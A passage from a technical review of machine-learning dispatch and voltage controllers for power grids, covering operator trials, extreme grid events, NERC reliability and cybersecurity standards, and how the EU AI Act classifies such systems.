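One model forecast PJM's exchange of power with neighbouring grids and did exceptionally well on some of the connections. PJM planned to use it but cancelled the project because nobody had time to evaluate and maintain the model. A second project looked for unusual bids in a market where companies hedge against congestion costs. Changes in the market data kept breaking its displays, and analysts could not tell from an unusual bid what they should do.

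A third project detected anomalies in local demand. Staff could watch a storm move across the region in the data, but this did not help them decide how to respond. A fourth project used a model to predict from outage tickets when new equipment would be switched on. Each company's tickets needed different preparation, so PJM left the task to people.

Walter and colleagues do not give poor accuracy as the main reason for stopping any of these projects. A dispatch policy could likewise pass every test on recorded data and still be unusable because nobody is available to maintain it. PJM's experience is consistent with the estimate in the retraining section that validation and delay would probably cost more than computing, although its projects were much simpler than dispatch.

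PJM also found it hard to decide when a model has deteriorated enough that it should be retrained or replaced by a backup. Performance can decline slowly, and an alarm is useful only if someone is free to respond.

### Tools that advise operators

The broadest survey of operators, *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* from CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, draws on answers from 109 participants in 26 countries, 58 of them system operators. Five applications were chosen for their maturity and the industry's interest in them: forecasting renewable output, assessing whether the grid would survive a disturbance, managing alarms, inspecting equipment from images, and relieving congestion, which is the only one close to dispatch.

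The survey took place in late 2022 and early 2023, so it is out of date as a measure of adoption. It asked about applications under consideration as well as those in use. Drawing on experience in financial markets, CIGRE warns that with less human oversight, staff may understand less about the consequences of a model's decisions.

One congestion tool has reached a control room in the Netherlands. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe it in *GridOptions Tool*. TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, uses it in the evening to plan for the next day, on a part of its 110 kV grid with nine controllable substations. The full method has four steps:

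1. It calculates the flows for every permitted substation layout, with all equipment in service and after single failures, using the DC approximation.
2. It keeps layouts that stay within the limits for as much of the day as possible.
3. It searches for sequences of these layouts that balance line loading against the amount of switching, and selects 20 to 30 varied plans.
4. It checks the selected plans with full AC calculations in the software that operators already use. An operator then chooses.

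Relatively simple plans could often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. This figure appears to come from calculations on forecast conditions, not from measurements taken after operators had carried out the switching. Viebahn and colleagues leave a fuller analysis of many congested days to a separate article.

GridOptions produces its plans through search and optimisation, so it is evidence about advice in general but not about learned policies. Machine learning is one of several ways the developers might speed it up.

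The trial revealed a problem that a simulator would miss. Operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan before they can use it, and a new set of plans every day would have been too much to take in. TenneT therefore started with a fixed shortlist, which it can update about once a month. A learned policy that proposed new switching actions every five minutes would make the problem far worse. Operators might approve its proposals without really checking them, in which case the system would in effect be making the decisions.

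AI4REALNET, a European research project that runs from October 2023 to March 2027, studies learned policies. Its partners include TenneT and RTE, and it covers railways and air traffic as well as electricity. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official report for the year to September 2025, sets out 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios. The tests include simulated failures and cyberattacks, and protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust. The report does not describe any control of a live grid.

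In *AINETUS*, a February 2026 presentation of the project's assistant for grid operators, Bessa announced plans to combine the assistant's components on a virtual machine at RTE that April. If the components ran together there, it would show that they are compatible, but it would be weak evidence about the quality of their decisions. The assistant includes a function that tries to predict when its learned agent will fail. LF Energy, the open-source organisation that hosts the software, names the Grid2Op simulator as the environment for training and validation. According to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, one of the project's two electricity use cases covers the move from simulation to real operation, including warnings when the data are too poor for full autonomy.

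Work in Germany is at a similar stage. *InnOpTEM* compares reinforcement learning with three other ways of adding switching to congestion management, for now mainly as decision support. *Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control* aims at a recommendation system for future control rooms. GridCompanion, an assistant that the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST presented in April 2026, helps staff analyse the grid but does not intervene in its operation, according to VDE (2026).

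In *Large scale operational validation and upscaling of state-of-the-art (Generative) AI tools*, a CORDIS call for projects in 2027, the EU is still asking for larger trials and expects applicants to validate their tools on operational grids.

### Learned control on operators' data

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested their voltage control policies only in simulation, although the title of their paper, *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, suggests a field trial. The real-world element is a detailed grid model from ISO New England, where several of the researchers work. They reduced it from about 21,000 buses to about 1,200 for the analysis. The policies corrected voltages more than 5% from nominal, which is one part of grid control and does not involve choosing the cheapest generation.

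The researchers first examined how training on an inaccurate grid model affects a policy. On networks with 14 and 200 buses, they changed the impedance of the lines by up to 20% during training, then tested the policies with the correct values. The policies still controlled voltage well, though the model errors affected how well they reduced losses. This is encouraging for impedance errors, but recording an open line as closed could be much more harmful.

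They then trained a policy on 20 selected outages of one or two elements in the New England model and tested it on 10 new ones. In 5,000 test scenarios, it corrected every voltage violation in a single step. This is better than most of the results on new layouts in the section on unfamiliar states, but the test covered very few of the possible outages. The reduced model has about 3,400 branches, which can fail in almost 5.8 million pairs. Shi and colleagues also did not compare the policy with a conventional voltage controller. In some of the scenarios with the original 20 outages, the loss of a line had removed the violation before the policy acted.

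A test on the 200-bus network shows why operators' involvement is useful. Operators want to avoid needless adjustments, but one policy rewarded only for voltage adjusted 16 or 17 of the 17 available transformers in 98% of test cases. When the researchers added a large enough reward for leaving equipment alone, the policy never adjusted more than 11.

Chinese researchers have come closer to live use. In *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, Diao, Shi and colleagues describe a prototype in the control centre of the Jiangsu provincial grid. It exchanges data with the operator's energy management system every five minutes and takes under 20 milliseconds to compute actions that regulate voltage and reduce losses. It continues to train periodically after its initial offline training, a rare example of an adaptive controller in a control centre.

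Diao and colleagues cite numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid as evidence of the software's effectiveness. Such studies can show that the software handles live data and what its actions should achieve according to a model, but not what the actions did to the grid or whether anyone carried them out.

Two related studies were offline. *Multi-Stage Transmission Line Flow Control Using Centralized and Decentralized Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) used real planning cases from Zhejiang province. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested frozen policies on operating data from the East China grid. Three of these policies solved every frequency problem but left overloaded lines in 68, 86 and 16 cases, which a trial that reported only frequency would have missed.

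Closed-loop trials on real equipment do exist at a much smaller scale, such as those of the home energy controllers with a preset safe policy mentioned in the section on safeguards. A mistake there might trip a household's circuit breaker but could not start cascading failures across a transmission grid.

### New York's inquiry and the problem of reconstruction

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to submit an inventory of all their AI systems within 60 days, along with their policies for using them. Walton (2026) calls this an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, but the order only opened an inquiry and contains no findings about how well the systems work. Utilities will also have to report twice a year, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News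 International, 2026).

The known uses of AI by utilities are only loosely related to dispatch. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists inspections, outage modelling and customer service. The version of Walton's article in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* adds predicting electricity use and analysing drone images to manage vegetation.

The inventories may reveal little about learned dispatch for two reasons. First, the order concerns utilities, but a separate organisation, the New York Independent System Operator, dispatches the state's transmission grid. Second, the commission defines AI broadly enough to include any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. A conventional optimiser might fit that definition, so a useful inventory would have to state how each system works and whether its output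 reaches equipment directly.

A month later, Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reported that outputs that were uneven or could not be audited were holding back wider use. One expert told her publication that few utilities could establish afterwards what data an AI system had used, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey finding, but any field trial would need to make such a review possible.

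The first two parts are fairly easy for a frozen dispatch policy. Engineers can rerun a decision if the operator stores the input data, model version and software settings. They also need a record of any correction by a safeguard and of the dispatch that generators received. An adaptive controller makes this harder because the operator must save a copy of the parameters after every update. In both cases, the records don't show why the network produced a particular output, though engineers can change one input at a time and see how the output changes.

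### Conditions outside past experience

The following real events show how far a grid can depart from its usual conditions. A learned dispatch controller might one day have to handle such states, but none of these cases is evidence that one failed.

Walter and colleagues note that weekday peak demand in PJM's area fell by 10.4% on average during the pandemic restrictions of March to May 2020. In ML-OPF-Bench's ordinary training data, total demand has a standard deviation of only about 1.2% if the loads are equal in size, so a fall of 10.4% would be almost nine standard deviations. Several years of real demand data would include totals that low, on weekends or in mild weather. For a model trained on such data, the combination of low demand and an ordinary working day would be new, which is a bigger problem for forecasting than for a dispatch policy that receives the actual load.

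A windstorm in 2022 was a more severe test, with 16 simultaneous transmission outages on PJM's system and 10 possible further failures that threatened to overload several parts of the grid. PJM ordered a utility to disconnect customers in advance because of the risk of cascading outages. Conventional methods were also difficult to apply to this state, because PJM's tools and procedures mainly address one failure and one overloaded element at a time.

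No training set could include every such outage. The 118-bus test grid has 186 branches, which gives 17,205 possible pairs and about $5 \times 10^{22}$ sets of 16. A learned controller would have to generalise from a tiny sample. PJM researchers later developed a method that combines optimisation with machine learning to plan disconnections in this kind of emergency. The method passed its tests, but PJM staff concluded that an operator would still have to verify each plan.

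In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand in Virginia disappeared from the grid almost at once. NERC's review traced this to a transmission line fault that caused repeated voltage dips, which led the data centres' own protection to switch them to backup power. Operators usually prepare for a sudden loss of generation or a line, but this event left them with too much generation. Many large loads disconnected together for the same reason, so training data that vary each load independently would almost never contain such an event.

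An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, found that during the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, rising voltages led generators to disconnect, which pushed voltages higher still. A controller trained on DC-OPF could not represent this process because DC-OPF treats voltages as fixed. Even a controller with a full AC model would have been too slow if it acted every five minutes, because the final collapse took less than a minute. Dispatch could have helped only beforehand, by leaving the grid with more capacity to control voltage.

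### What a field trial can add

A field trial can expose problems that nobody thought to put in a simulator, such as ERCOT's undetected data errors, PJM's lack of maintenance staff and the TenneT operators' limited time to study new plans. Live operation also shows whether generators follow their instructions and whether measured flows match predictions.

The amount of evidence a trial provides depends on how it is run. In open loop, an operator can compare a policy's proposals with actual dispatches on live data at no risk to the grid, but the proposals are not carried out, so their physical effects cannot be measured. In advisory use, only the proposals that an operator approves take effect, so a good record reflects the operator's judgement as much as the model. An advisory trial should therefore also include a record of the rejected proposals and simulations of their effects.

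Closed-loop trials are the most informative and the riskiest, so they tend to start small. ERCOT's two-hour test of its conventional dispatch system in September 2025 covered only 24 five-minute intervals, though the system had already run in open loop. If a year of independent intervals passed without a violation, the calculation used earlier for a retrained policy would give 95% confidence that violations occur fewer than about three times a year.

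Even a one-year trial can be too short to include rare events. A type of emergency that happens once a decade on average has less than a 10% chance of occurring during the trial. Simulation is better for such cases because researchers can repeat an event and change one factor at a time, but they must first have thought of the event and be able to model it. Both kinds of test could easily have missed the data-centre loss in Virginia.

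The published record is also selective. Companies have little reason to publicise a failed trial, though PJM is an exception. Several recent accounts come from businesses that sell the tools. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* presents field lessons from Khuhro, an executive at the software company OATI, and Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) is a case story about a vendor's assistant for operators. *The Evolution of Grid Operations* is La Javaness' account of a dispatching assistant it is still developing, which learns by imitating operators. Such accounts can show what a product is meant to do but are weak evidence that it works.

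Even the more independent sources have contributors in common. Bessa coordinates AI4REALNET and was secretary of the CIGRE working group, which also included Kop, a developer of GridOptions. Di Shi co-authored both the New England and Jiangsu studies. Their expertise is an advantage, but agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

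## Reliability rules any dispatch controller must satisfy

A grid operator is responsible for the results of a dispatch, whatever software computed it. In the United States, NERC develops reliability standards under the Federal Power Act, FERC approves them, and either body can enforce them. More than 1,800 organisations must comply with over 100 standards, according to NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the Department of Energy in April 2024. Transmission operators in the EU must follow the System Operation Guideline, Regulation 2017/1485.

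The standards discussed here bind the organisation that runs the grid, and none is specific to learned controllers. A learned controller is relevant because it can affect whether that organisation complies. The table lists the main North American standards for dispatch. Its last column suggests useful evidence about a learned controller, which the standards do not require.

| Standard | Duty | Time limit | Useful evidence about a learned controller |
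|---|---|---|---|
| TOP-001-6 | Stay within critical limits and assess the grid regularly | 30 minutes for each | Longest violation, including after line failures |
| BAL-001 | Keep generation and demand in balance | 12-month average, and 30 minutes in a row | Minute-by-minute balance in simulation |
| BAL-002 | Recover from a sudden loss of generation | 15 minutes | Usable reserve left in every dispatch |
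| TOP-010-1(i) | Check the quality of data and analysis | Continuous | Warnings when inputs or results are unreliable |
| PER-003 | Staff real-time positions with certified operators | Continuous | Trials of whether operators notice a bad dispatch and take over |
| CIP-010-4 | Control changes to critical computer systems | Before and after each change | Version records and test results |

### Limits and regular assessments

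NERC's *TOP-001-6* covers real-time transmission operations and sets different rules for two kinds of limit. A system operating limit can be any limit on the grid, such as the capacity of a line. An interconnection reliability operating limit is one whose violation could cause instability or cascading outages. Operators may exceed an interconnection reliability operating limit only for a set time, which NERC caps at 30 minutes. When they find that the grid has exceeded any other system operating limit, they must start a plan to correct it. A short overload on an ordinary line is therefore not automatically a breach of the standard, but operators breach it if they ignore the overload.

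Transmission operators must also make sure that a "real-time assessment" is done at least every 30 minutes. It examines the grid's present state and what would happen after possible failures. ReliabilityFirst (2021), one of the regional bodies that monitor compliance, lists equipment ratings and outages of lines and generators among the assessment's inputs, and notes that an outside company may provide the assessment.

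An operator who did only the minimum would assess one of the six five-minute dispatches in each thirty-minute period, although many could choose to assess more often. Between assessments, continuous monitoring would reveal an existing overload, but not a dispatch that would overload a line after the next failure. A learned controller that ignored N-1 security could therefore leave the grid exposed to such a failure for almost half an hour before anyone noticed.

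When different parties have different values for the same limit, TOP-001-6 requires the operator to use the most restrictive one. FERC also requires transmission providers to adjust line ratings for air temperature, as it notes in the agenda for a conference on grid software (FERC, 2026). A network whose only input is demand, like the one in the hot-day example, cannot follow such a rating by itself, so its operator would need a safeguard that receives the up-to-date limit.

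### Balancing standards

BAL-001 uses the area control error, or ACE. This is the difference between an area's actual and scheduled exchange of power with its neighbours, adjusted for the help the area owes when frequency drifts. One of the standard's two tests is an average over twelve months:

$$
\text{average of}\;\left(\frac{\mathrm{ACE}}{-10B}\cdot \Delta F\right) \;\le\; \varepsilon^2
$$

Here ΔF is the deviation of frequency from its scheduled value, and ε is a target for the whole synchronised grid. *B* is a negative number that describes how strongly the area should respond to a frequency change. An area that generates too little raises the average when frequency is low but lowers it when frequency is high, because the shortfall then helps bring frequency back down.

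If the only test were an average, an area could make up for a dangerous hour with good months. The other test therefore requires that an area's ACE not stay beyond a frequency-dependent limit for more than 30 consecutive minutes.

BAL-002 covers the sudden loss of a large generator or a similar event. The balancing authority must restore its ACE within 15 minutes, or three five-minute dispatches, and must plan to hold enough reserve for the largest single loss. The cheapest dispatch for current demand may not leave that reserve. Most of the OPF tests described earlier scored costs and network limits, so they provide little evidence about whether a controller would meet these requirements. Compliance also depends on automatic generation control, so a good balancing record may be due as much to that system as to the dispatch policy.

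### Why averages are not enough

Suppose a policy costs 0.1% more than the optimum on average and exceeds a critical limit in 0.1% of five-minute intervals, which is about 105 intervals, or almost nine hours, a year. If the violations are isolated, each lasts five minutes and none breaks a 30-minute rule. If they are consecutive on one hot day, the grid stays outside the limit for almost nine hours unless somebody intervenes. Only the first case complies with the rule, even though the cost gap and violation rate are the same in both.

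The second pattern is a realistic worry because failures tend to occur together, as they did in Afrin and Ardakanian's extreme-weather test. An operator therefore needs to know not only the average but also the longest run of violations and how quickly a safeguard would end it.

For penalties, TOP-001-6 grades missed assessments by number, from "lower" severity for one missed half-hour in a day to "severe" for four. Staying outside a critical limit too long or failing to start a corrective plan always counts as severe, however well the operator performed during the rest of the year.

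A model can have respectable overall accuracy and still make the errors that matter. In a teaching example from Texas RE, the regional reliability body for most of Texas, Dziho (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) trained a model to identify buses at risk of voltage problems on a small distribution network. The model classified 84% of the 45 test buses correctly but missed 5 of the 21 that were at risk. The example used one snapshot of the network and artificial thresholds, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how operational tools would perform.

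### The quality of tools and the role of operators

TOP-010-1(i) requires operators to have procedures for judging the quality of their real-time data and of the analysis in their assessments. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives three example criteria for the analysis: the solver's tolerance, whether it converged, and how far the results differ from real-time data. Operators must also be able to see how good the results are. A parallel standard applies to reliability coordinators, who oversee wider areas.

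An ordinary neural network computes its output in a single pass, so failure to converge can't serve as a warning sign. Comparing predicted flows with measured ones still works as a check. Checking a dispatch this way is harder because no meter shows what the cheapest secure dispatch would have been.

The analysis requirement covers assessments, so it may not apply to a model that only proposes generator settings. It would apply if an operator used a learned model to study more possible failures in real time, which ERCOT has suggested as a future use. Such a model could affect security more than one that proposes dispatches, because operators would rely on it to find bad dispatches.

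PER-003 requires certified people in the positions responsible for real-time operation. A controller cannot be certified, so it cannot formally replace them. But the standard does not specify what share of decisions operators must make themselves. TOP-001-6 also gives operators the specific authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of control equipment and monitoring tools.

### The European guideline

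The System Operation Guideline imposes similar duties at a shorter interval. Each transmission operator sets voltage and current limits for its equipment. At least every 15 minutes, it must check whether the grid would stay within those limits after each failure on a defined list. If not, the operator must prepare and activate remedial actions, such as switching lines or changing generation, to restore N-1 security as soon as possible.

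The guideline allows exceptions to N-1 security during switching and while the operator prepares and activates a remedy. An operator may also accept a failure whose consequences would stay local, unless the member state decides otherwise. An evaluation that counted every N-1 violation equally would therefore be stricter than the law in some cases. It would also not show whether the operator could correct the remaining violations in time.

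The most relevant evidence for a learned controller would be a replay that tests its dispatches against the operator's own list of failures and reports the time needed to correct each problem. RL2Grid's random failures are not a substitute for that list. The EU AI Act is a separate law that regulates AI systems themselves.

### Advice and recent decisions

NERC gave advice on AI in its November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, and in its comments to the Department of Energy earlier that year. Operators can ignore this advice without breaching a standard.

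In those comments, NERC gives a preliminary view that AI could improve tasks including economic dispatch, unit commitment and frequency control. According to a footnote, NERC drew the list from public material, including a 2016 slide presentation and some AI-generated text. The list therefore suggests that NERC, which writes the standards, is interested in these uses, but it is not evidence that learned dispatch is ready.

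NERC also suggests that AI tools could let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. That might ease a staff shortage, but it conflicts with using human review as a safeguard, because operators who depend on a tool for lack of experience are less likely to recognise its mistakes. Dziho instead describes AI as a tool that should not replace operators, and advises that humans review its recommendations.

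In 2026, FERC has acted on AI mainly as a consumer of electricity. On 16 July it ordered NERC to develop mandatory standards for "computational loads" such as data centres (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026, *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*). The order does not regulate AI as a controller, but it could affect one indirectly, because new rules on how data centres respond to voltage dips would change the disturbances a controller has to handle.

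The software conference, held the same month, was for discussion and set no rules. Its agenda included questions about how real-time analytics and software for choosing network layouts are changing operators' work. One presentation described a neural network that forecasts demand in the MISO area of the central United States, which fits the pattern of operators adopting learned models first for forecasting.

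### Change control for a retrained model

When a large operator retrains a learned controller that runs in closed loop, the closest thing to a rule about replacing the old version is CIP-010-4, a cybersecurity standard. It applies to computer systems that belong to medium- or high-impact sites and could harm the grid within 15 minutes if they failed or were misused. A controller that sends out a new dispatch every five minutes would very probably be covered, though an advisory tool might not be.

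The standard requires a baseline record of each system's software, open network ports and security patches. The operator must authorise and document any change from this baseline, then check that the change has not weakened security controls. On high-impact systems, the operator must also test the change before deploying it. According to Texas RE training slides, operators of these systems must also look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

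It is unclear whether new parameters count as a software change. An operator could reasonably record the retrained model as a new version of a custom program. It could also treat the parameters as data, like an updated demand forecast, which would leave the baseline unchanged. The retrained model would have the same physical effects under either classification.

Operators must verify the source and integrity of certain software before installing it, but this requirement may not apply to a learned model, even one recorded as software. *CIP-010-4 R1*, a Texas RE presentation (Ferris, 2025), lists the parts of the baseline that the requirement covers, and custom software is not among them. For a model trained in-house, the greater risk is probably corrupted training data, which a check of the finished file would not detect.

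A new version of the standard will probably make retraining less likely to trigger these duties. In March 2026, FERC approved NERC's *CIP-010-5* in an order that updates eleven cybersecurity standards for virtual machines, which are software versions of physical computers. The new standards become mandatory in 2028, but operators can adopt them from late November 2026. CIP-010-5 requires operators to define and authorise the changes that alter the behaviour of a security control. Software updates are among the examples of changes that may do so, but the new parameters from retraining can change every dispatch without affecting a password, a network port or a virus scanner.

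Where the duty applies to a high-impact system, CIP-010-5 requires the operator to test the change in an environment as close as possible to the real one, or carefully in the real one, and to document how it accounted for any differences. The test is meant to check that security controls still work, so a model could pass it and still overload a line when dispatching.

The table follows the replacement from approval to records.

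| Stage | What the standards require | What they leave to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | An authorised and documented change, if it falls under CIP-010 | Who judges the new dispatches, and by what threshold |
| Testing | Security controls that still work | Tests of cost, violations and unfamiliar states |
| Switch-over | Operators' authority over planned outages of control equipment | Whether the model runs in open loop first |
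| Operation | An assessment every 30 minutes and a response to exceeded limits | When to retire a model that is getting worse |
| Fallback | Continued assessments if the usual tools fail | Which dispatch method takes over, and how often to test it |
| Records | Evidence of the change for three calendar years | The inputs and model version behind each dispatch |

Approving an outage means approving its timing. An operator on shift can postpone the switch to a retrained model because a storm is coming, but TOP-001-6 does not require anyone to show that operator how the new model compares with the old one. If the software can load new parameters without interrupting service, there may be no outage to approve.

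TOP-001-6 requires redundant equipment for exchanging data in the main control centre. Operators must test it every 90 days and start repairs within two hours of a failed test. The standard does not require a similar test for a backup method of dispatch. NERC guidance written for an earlier version of TOP-001 explains how to complete an assessment after losing the usual analysis software or even the whole energy management system. Operators must still keep the grid reliable when a controller fails. They would soon struggle to do so without a working fallback, but they have to decide what that fallback should be.

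The records may also not be kept long enough to explain a bad dispatch. Under TOP-001-6, operators normally keep evidence of their assessments for 30 days and operator logs for at least 90. Auditors can ask for other proof of compliance going back to the last audit. If bad input data went unnoticed for months, as at ERCOT, investigators might be able to find out when the model was installed but not what data it received.

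A controller that updates itself continuously fits the new standard even less well. Under CIP-010-5, one example of acceptable evidence is a record that authorises a system to make changes automatically. This makes sense for virtual machines, which software can rebuild from an already approved image. With a learning controller, an operator could approve the update procedure but could not test the future parameters, because they would not yet exist.

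### Whether the existing rules are enough

Dziho recommends fitting AI into the existing NERC and cybersecurity frameworks. The standards support this view because their main operating duties concern results. An operator cannot excuse a prolonged overload because a neural network caused it. TOP-001-6 already includes automated software among the tools in an operating plan. None of the standards described here sets an accuracy test for conventional optimisers either, although these can also produce harmful dispatches from wrong data. It would be odd to require one for a learned model that only gives a solver its starting point.

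The argument is weaker for closed-loop control, because most rules about results apply after something has gone wrong. A security test is not enough after retraining, which can change the dispatch even in states that no test covered. Under the operating standards, engineers would discover such a change only once the controller reached one of those states. A security test may be enough for an update to a conventional optimiser, because engineers can specify and check its behaviour in advance.

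Rules can depend on assumptions about technology, as recent experience with virtual machines shows. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) explains that the earlier cybersecurity standards largely assumed physical devices inside a security perimeter. NERC asked for approval of the revised standards in July 2024, and they will not be mandatory until 2028. If learned controllers need similar changes and the process starts only after operators have installed them, the new rules could come several years late.

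The revised standards let operators use an alternative measure when a system technically cannot perform a required security action. In the same order, *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), FERC objects that operators could grant themselves this exception without telling anyone, so it told NERC to set criteria and require reports, but did not insist on approval in advance. A similar rule for learned dispatch could require operators to report each new model, its test results and its fallback, without making a regulator approve every retraining.

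If an independent, conventional analysis checks every dispatch for possible failures and can block it before it does harm, the existing duties cover most of the risk, and a poor model mainly wastes money. TOP-001-6 does not require a check of every dispatch or an assessment that is independent of the controller. An operator could therefore use the same learned model of the grid to choose a dispatch and to assess it, and an error in that model could go undetected in both steps.

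## AI law, safety standards and security guidance for controllers that keep learning

The reliability rules in the previous section bind the organisation that runs the grid. The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) regulates the AI system itself and has specific provisions for systems that keep learning after deployment. Most of its demanding duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. For electricity, those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 113 of the Act to postpone them to 2 December 2027. According to CERRE's think-tank report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the Commission had proposed tying the start to the availability of standards and guidance, but the legislators chose fixed dates.

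### Whether the Act applies at all

The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Most machine learning fits this definition, but the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude models that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods while maintaining performance. One example is a model that helps allocate power and bandwidth in a satellite network. A neural network that imitates an OPF solver does a similar job for a grid, so its developer could argue that the Act does not cover it.

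This argument is strongest for a warm start, where a conventional solver still produces the dispatch, and weaker for a network that replaces the solver. The plain network in ML-OPF-Bench came close to the solver's performance only on loads like those it was trained on, and it failed under heavy loading. The guidelines also treat many years of established use as a sign that a system falls outside the definition, but learned dispatch has no such record.

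A policy that keeps learning would very probably count as an AI system. The guidelines list reinforcement learning among AI techniques, and their exclusion covers automatic adjustments that make a calculation more efficient, not ones that change how the system decides. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

### The safety-component test

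Under point 2 of Annex III, an AI system is high-risk if its provider intends it to be a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the Commission's draft guidelines also require that a member state has designated the organisation deploying the system as a "critical entity". A national transmission operator would probably meet this condition, but the same software at a small, undesignated company would not be high-risk.

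The amending regulation also redefined "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation and automation. The next paragraph overrides this exclusion when a failure would endanger health and safety.

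Recital 55, an explanatory passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*, suggests a narrower reading. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but that the infrastructure can function without. A fire alarm fits this description better than a dispatch controller.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May, before the new definition became law. The table gives the main electricity examples from *Critical Infrastructure*, a Commission web page that accompanies the draft.

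| Use of AI | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drones guarding a site | Yes | Direct protection of the infrastructure |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | Link to critical functions |
| Anomaly detection that an operator checks | No | Only informs the operator |
| Warnings of possible outages | No | One precaution among several, with no action of its own |
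| Demand forecasts for grid optimisation | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Forecasts of grid imbalances | No | No direct link to harm |

The two anomaly detectors are hard to tell apart because both help people decide how to run a grid. The last example is also surprising because the Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could lead to suboptimal dispatch and affect grid stability. No example covers AI that issues dispatch instructions. The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

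### Advice, closed-loop control and safeguards

An advisory dispatch tool is probably not high-risk if an operator or a conventional optimiser makes an independent decision. Such a tool resembles the outage warnings in the table, which give the operator more options but take no action. But the presence of a human is not enough to keep a tool out of the high-risk category. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, another law firm's summary, reports that human involvement does not affect classification because it cannot change a system's purpose. This matters most for tools whose proposals operators approve without checking.

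The texts support both answers on whether a closed-loop dispatch controller is a safety component. A provider could argue that the controller's purpose is to lower costs, and that recital 55 excludes components the grid needs in order to function. However, OPF also enforces line limits, so a controller that replaces it is not used "solely" for non-safety tasks. The part of the definition about failure is also relevant, because a bad dispatch can damage a line or contribute to a blackout. Recital 55 can help interpret the definition in the article but cannot override it.

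The Commission's road traffic examples support the same conclusion. They treat a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not one that analyses traffic without triggering changes. Closed-loop dispatch is therefore probably high-risk, at least when there is no independent check between the controller and the generators. The case is weaker if a conventional check can block every harmful dispatch, because a failure of the controller alone would then endanger nobody. An operator would still be wise to plan for high-risk classification.

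The clearest case is a learned safeguard, such as a neural network that detects unfamiliar states and automatically hands control to an optimiser. Its purpose is to prevent harm, and McCann FitzGerald list direct protection of infrastructure among the draft's six safety functions. A detector that only alerts the operator might not be covered, as with the outage warnings. A projection or power-flow check that follows rules written by engineers would probably not count as an AI system. The Act could therefore regulate a learned detector more strictly than the policy it supervises, which gives operators a reason to prefer conventional safeguards.

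Under the draft guidelines, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its sales material promotes them. An operator that connects an advisory tool directly to its generators may become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and take on all the duties of that role.

The original vendor must then normally share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendment, this duty does not apply if the vendor has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. An operator that might later want closed-loop control should therefore include a right to this information in the purchase contract.

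### How wide the definition should be

Eurelectric (2025), the European electricity industry's association, asked the Commission to limit the high-risk class to AI that directly affects safety components in the electricity supply. It argues that a broader class would add compliance work without improving safety. It also warns that documentation and logging requirements could make some projects uneconomic, and that companies that lack resources could have to shut down useful algorithms.

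Eurelectric's concern is plausible, although the summary of its response gives no cost figures and its members would bear the costs. PJM, for example, cancelled an accurate forecasting model because nobody had time to maintain it. Eurelectric also asks whether a company that uses its own high-risk system would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Such a company is both provider and deployer, but this concern is weaker because Article 27 exempts critical-infrastructure systems from that assessment.

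Supporters of a wider definition fear that influential systems will face almost no duties. The Florence School reports a common criticism that the definition could leave out promising uses such as demand-side management, in which software shifts customers' consumption. One faulty update to thousands of batteries or heat pumps could change demand by hundreds of megawatts at once, even though each device is harmless on its own. The sudden loss of data-centre load in Virginia had a different cause, but it shows how much it can matter when many loads respond at once.

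The School also notes that the Act contains no liability rules. If an AI malfunction damages the electricity network, the claimant may have to rely on national law, which differs between member states.

Jørgensen and Ma (2025), in *Regulating AI in the Energy Sector*, interpret the Act broadly, writing that a system that balances supply and demand could be high-risk if a malfunction might threaten safety or the continuity of service. Their review is weak evidence about the current text because it treats the Act as a proposal still before the legislature, although the Act had entered into force in August 2024. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a trade report that does take the amendment into account, also counts AI that ensures load distribution and grid stability as covered.

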